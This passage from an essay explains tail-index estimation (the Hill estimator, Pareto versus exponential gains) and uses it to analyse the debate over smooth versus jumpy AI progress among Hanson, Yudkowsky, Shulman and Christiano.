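A test that used the whole distribution of changes, not just the largest, would separate the models somewhat better. Observing every innovation would settle which of these two models is right, but through the small gains rather than the large ones. Under the exponential model, 28% of innovations have a log-gain below 0.017, while under this Pareto model none do.

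### Estimating the tail index

Where people have measured individual gains, they can estimate the tail index directly. The usual method is the Hill estimator. Sort the log-gains from largest to smallest as X(1), X(2) and so on, choose a number k of the largest, and average the logarithms of their ratios to the next one down:

γ̂ = (1/k)·[ln(X(1)/X(k+1)) + … + ln(X(k)/X(k+1))], with α estimated as 1/γ̂.

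It works because the logarithm of a Pareto variable, measured from any threshold, is exponential with mean 1/α. The estimator simply measures that mean.

Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri (2025) note in *Adaptive tail index estimation* that for exact Pareto data the standard deviation of γ̂ is γ/√k, where γ = 1/α. The estimate of α therefore has an error of about α/√k. Here k counts only the largest gains used in the estimate, however many small ones there are.

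The NanoGPT records illustrate how little we can learn from a short list. With k = 4, which uses only the five largest log-gains, the Hill estimate of the tail index is 2.6, with an error of about 1.3. That range includes both infinite variance and tails thin enough for quick averaging.

If α is 1.5, showing that it is two standard errors below 2 takes k = 36 innovations from the power-law tail. If only the top tenth of innovations follow a power law, that requires measuring 360 innovations, which would take 18 years at 20 a year. If α is 1.8, showing that it is below 2 with the same confidence would require measuring more than 3,000.

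These figures assume an exact power law above the threshold. For real data, *On Tail Index Estimation based on Multivariate Data* (2014) warns that the estimate can be significantly biased, depending on k and on how quickly the tail settles into a power law. A small k gives a noisy estimate, and a large k includes gains that don't belong to the tail. Lederer and colleagues developed a rule for choosing k without estimating the bias. They reason that if k is small enough to keep the bias below the random error, the total error is at most about twice the random error.

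The Hill estimator can be biased in either direction. It typically gives about 1.1, with an apparent error of 0.2, when applied to the top 30 of 300 draws from a lognormal with s = 2. The lognormal has finite variance, but that result looks like solid evidence for infinite variance. *Levy-stable distributions revisited* reports that the estimator runs much too high for stable distributions with α close to 2. One of its simulations gave a far-tail estimate of 2.07, although α cannot exceed 2 in a stable distribution. An estimate a little above 2 therefore does not rule out infinite variance.

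Even so, a list of individual gains is more informative about the tail than a smooth curve. With 200 log-gains, the Hill estimate from the top 20 is typically about 3.1 with an error of 0.7 if the log-gains are exponential, and 1.5 with an error of 0.3 if they are Pareto with α = 1.5. One decade of measured innovations would usually be enough to distinguish these two cases. It would not be enough to distinguish the exponential from a Pareto with α = 3, but forecasts based on those two would be nearly the same for most practical purposes.

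### What smoothness counts against

A smooth record most easily rules out frequent large jumps. If a technology has gone thirty years without a threefold gain, and the underlying process has not changed, such gains probably happen less than once a decade.

A smooth record is also evidence against log-gains with a tail index well below 1, because the largest gain would then supply a large part of the total however many innovations there were. At α = 2/3, the largest gain supplies less than a fifth of the total in only about one history in seven. So if no single year supplied as much as a fifth of a decade's growth, the record favours the exponential model of the running example over this one by nearly 7 to 1.

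This evidence builds up quickly, because the calculation applies separately to every decade. Five such decades in a row would have a probability of about one in 17,000 at α = 2/3, but fifty years without a threefold gain give odds of only 6.5 to 1 against α = 1.5. A smooth record can exclude tail indices below roughly 1 but not those above it. The boundary is not sharp, because an index of 0.9 produces a dominant gain much less reliably than an index of 0.5.

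The argument against a low index needs two conditions. The gains have to be independent, and each has to take effect at once.

The second condition often fails. If a threefold improvement spreads evenly through an industry over ten years, it adds 0.11 a year to log efficiency. That is a third of the ordinary yearly variation in the running example, so it wouldn't stand out on a chart. Scale-dependent gains break both conditions, which is how the transformer could supply 72% of the log-gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction even though the trend looked steady. A smooth curve is therefore consistent with a very concentrated source of progress, as long as its gain arrives gradually.

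### Changes in the process and in the measure

These calculations assume that the future resembles the past. If the number of innovations in the running example rose from 20 to 200 a year, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 22,000 every year instead of every ten years. The earlier record would show no sign of this change, which would not require any single innovation to be large. The new curve would also be smoother than the old one relative to its slope.

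Smooth progress can therefore be very fast. *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress* makes this point about AI, adding that slow progress can be erratic and that progress can be steady before and after a turning point without being steady through it. The essay tries to explain why machine learning has improved at a consistent rate in many domains despite having few major advances. Its suggested explanations include work on many separate parts of the training system, large numbers of small discoveries, and knowledge that builds up at a stable rate in people's heads.

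A comment on the essay adds that high-impact discoveries tend to come early, because people look for them and there are more ways to stumble on them. If that is right, future discoveries will tend to be smaller than those already on record. The shrinking gains in the NanoGPT records fit this idea, though the early gains came partly from importing published methods.

A smooth record of one quantity is also weak evidence against jumps in another that depends on it through a threshold. In a nuclear reactor, for example, the chain reaction depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. At 0.999, a chain that starts with one fission produces about 1,000 in all and then dies out. At 1.001, a chain that gets going can grow by a factor of about 22,000 in 10,000 generations. The two multiplication factors differ by only 0.2%, which would be too small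 to see on an efficiency curve.

### The dispute over AI as a dispute about tails

People have argued for well over a decade about whether AI will advance smoothly. They disagree partly about how large a single innovation can be.

The economist Robin Hanson expects AI progress to come in many small pieces, spread across the world. His main reason is that, as he reads the research on innovation in general, most of the value comes from many small innovations, with exceptions such as nuclear weapons. His second reason, recorded in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, is that he thinks intelligence consists of many tools that are not fully general, and that it will improve through many small improvements, as organisms and industries do.

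The top tenth of German patents held 88% of the total value, which counts against the first reason, at least in money terms. Hanson's claim is more plausible for log-gains, but there it does little to distinguish the two models compared above. The top tenth of innovations supply about a third of the total log-gain under the exponential and 46% under the Pareto with α = 1.5, so most progress comes from the other nine tenths in both. One can accept that most progress is small and still assign a 12% probability to a tenfold gain in the next decade.

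Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, cited AlphaGo Zero as counterevidence. The program learned the board game Go without human examples and quickly surpassed what people had learned over centuries. Hanson replied that one large event should barely change anyone's estimate of the distribution, just as one large earthquake should not change the estimated distribution of earthquakes, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

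Hanson's reply is right for someone who already believes in a heavy tail, as everyone does with earthquakes. But one event can be decisive against a belief in a thin tail, as the five-million-to-one figure above illustrates. So the reply supports keeping the view that large jumps are rare, but not the view that they are practically impossible.

Hanson also proposed using citations to test whether machine learning is unusually lumpy. Citations to scientific papers, divided by the average for their field and year, follow nearly the same lognormal curve in most fields. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually unequal, but Hanson expected that they would not be. The test is sensible but weak. Citations might depend only on how an advance ranks within its field, in which case the curve would be the same whatever the sizes of the advances. Hanson acknowledged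 this possibility but thought it unlikely. Citations could also follow attention more than efficiency, just as patent values depend on the size of the market.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the debate, argued for thin tails on statistical grounds. Thousands or millions of people contribute to technology, and past innovation, including in computer science, has been spread widely enough for the law of large numbers to hold as a first approximation. Shulman expects wild acceleration once AI speeds up its own development, but thinks a huge algorithmic jump at exactly that moment would be an additional coincidence and should be considered much less likely for that reason.

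That penalty applies even with a heavy tail. At α = 1.5 in the running example, the chance of a tenfold gain in any *particular* year is only 1.2%. However, the calculation treats the timing of the jump as independent of the acceleration. Yudkowsky thinks the discovery of some core method that generalises as widely as human thought would itself start the acceleration, so the two would happen together. The history of other technologies can't show whether such a method exists. Rob Bensinger, who commented on the discussion, similarly objected that facts about ship sizes and bridge lengths seem to have little bearing on which algorithms are possible.

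Another argument for heavy tails is that industries follow S-curves, improving rapidly at first, then leveling off and often declining. On this view, the heights of the curves are heavy-tailed, so a handful account for most of the total change, and the sum of many S-curves need not be smooth on a large scale. Defenders of steady growth answered that semiconductors, manufacturing and agriculture have had fairly continuous productivity gains for decades, and that Moore's law may itself be a series of S-curves, with new techniques replacing exhausted ones.

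The shape of the curves matters as much as their height. Suppose one S-curve raises efficiency a hundredfold and takes ten years to go from 10% to 90% of its log-gain. Its contribution peaks at about 0.5 a year. In the running example, where a normal year brings 1.0 ± 0.32, that would look like a run of good years with no visible jump. The S-curve would be easier to notice at its end, when growth drops back. Heavy-tailed heights are therefore compatible with smooth yearly data, and they create at least as much risk of a long slowdown as of a sudden leap for a forecaster.

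### Disagreements about what to measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued with Yudkowsky in 2021 about what smooth trends imply. They disagreed less about the trends themselves than they seemed to.

Christiano thinks that once people spend heavily on a technology, progress is mostly gradual. He expects a slightly worse AI to come before one that transforms the world, and to have large effects already. He attributes jumps like AlphaGo to a field moving from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and thinks even those amount to a few years of progress. He predicted that the world economy will probably double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, but gave the opposite outcome a probability of about 30%.

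Yudkowsky accepted that much of the record is smooth but denied that this mattered. He expected world output to stay on its trend until AI ended the world abruptly, partly because regulation keeps new technology from having large economic effects. He also expected most benchmark trends to continue in the short run, because people optimise for benchmarks. He expected the jumps to come when technology turns into ability and ability turns into impact. His example was that chimpanzees have nearly all of humans' biological equipment but far less than 10% of humans' effect on the environment.

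This disagreement is mainly about what to measure. Two people could agree on the tail index of every innovation in AI and still disagree about whether a small gain carries a system past a threshold, so more data on smooth efficiency curves will not resolve their disagreement. Christiano replied that engineers, unlike evolution, aim at usefulness directly, so usefulness should improve continuously even if other properties jump. That is a reasonable default for well-funded products, but it depends on people being able to see and pursue the useful property before it fully works.

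Smooth progress, as Christiano meant it, could still be fast. In one sketch, AI doubles the speed of AI research, then doubles it again after six months and again after another three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to only twelve months. The curve never jumps, but from outside it could easily look like a jump.

Christiano also argued that a new approach usually starts out worse than the existing one, so observers can follow two continuous curves and see in advance that they will cross. A critic agreed that a new idea often changes a trend's slope instead of its level, but concluded that extrapolating across such ideas works badly. Whether such a change counts as smooth depends on what the record includes, as it did when aeroplanes overtook ocean liners.

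The transformer raised the same difficulty. One participant refused to count the switch from LSTMs as a large jump because the measured effect was not that big. Another answered that LSTMs hardly improved beyond about 100 million parameters, so later systems could not have existed without the transformer. Both positions are understandable, because the participants were considering the switch at different amounts of compute. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the gain was about eightfold in small models and several hundredfold when extrapolated to large ones.

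Christiano's defenders pointed out that narrow fields progress in jumps and that broad averages smooth them out. A critic replied that the smoothness depends on how one weights the fields. The atomic bomb might be a small step in an average over all military technologies, but its impact was enormous. If impact is heavy-tailed, an average weighted by impact stays jumpy.

The strength of this reply depends on α, the tail index of impact. If the impacts of 100 fields follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the most important field typically has about 9% of the total weight. A threefold efficiency gain in that field raises the weighted average of log efficiency by about 0.1, which is easy to miss. With α = 0.7 and many fields, the top field has at least 30% of the weight on average, and the same gain raises the average by 0.33 or more. The critic is clearly right if α is below 1, but nobody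 in the exchange tried to determine empirically whether it is.

The part of the dispute about tails is easier to test. Christiano offered to bet on almost any quantity, but the two had trouble finding one on which they clearly disagreed. Ajeya Cotra, another participant, suggested betting on how many of a basket of performance measures would break upward from their trends within two or three years. Under the Pareto model with α = 1.5, a basket of 50 independent measures would have between five and six threefold gains in three years on average, and the chance of none would be about 0.4%. The exponential model predicts none. Getting as much evidence from a single curve would take 150 years. The test's weakness is again its assumption of independence. If most AI benchmarks depend on the same few models, 50 benchmarks provide far fewer than 50 separate histories.
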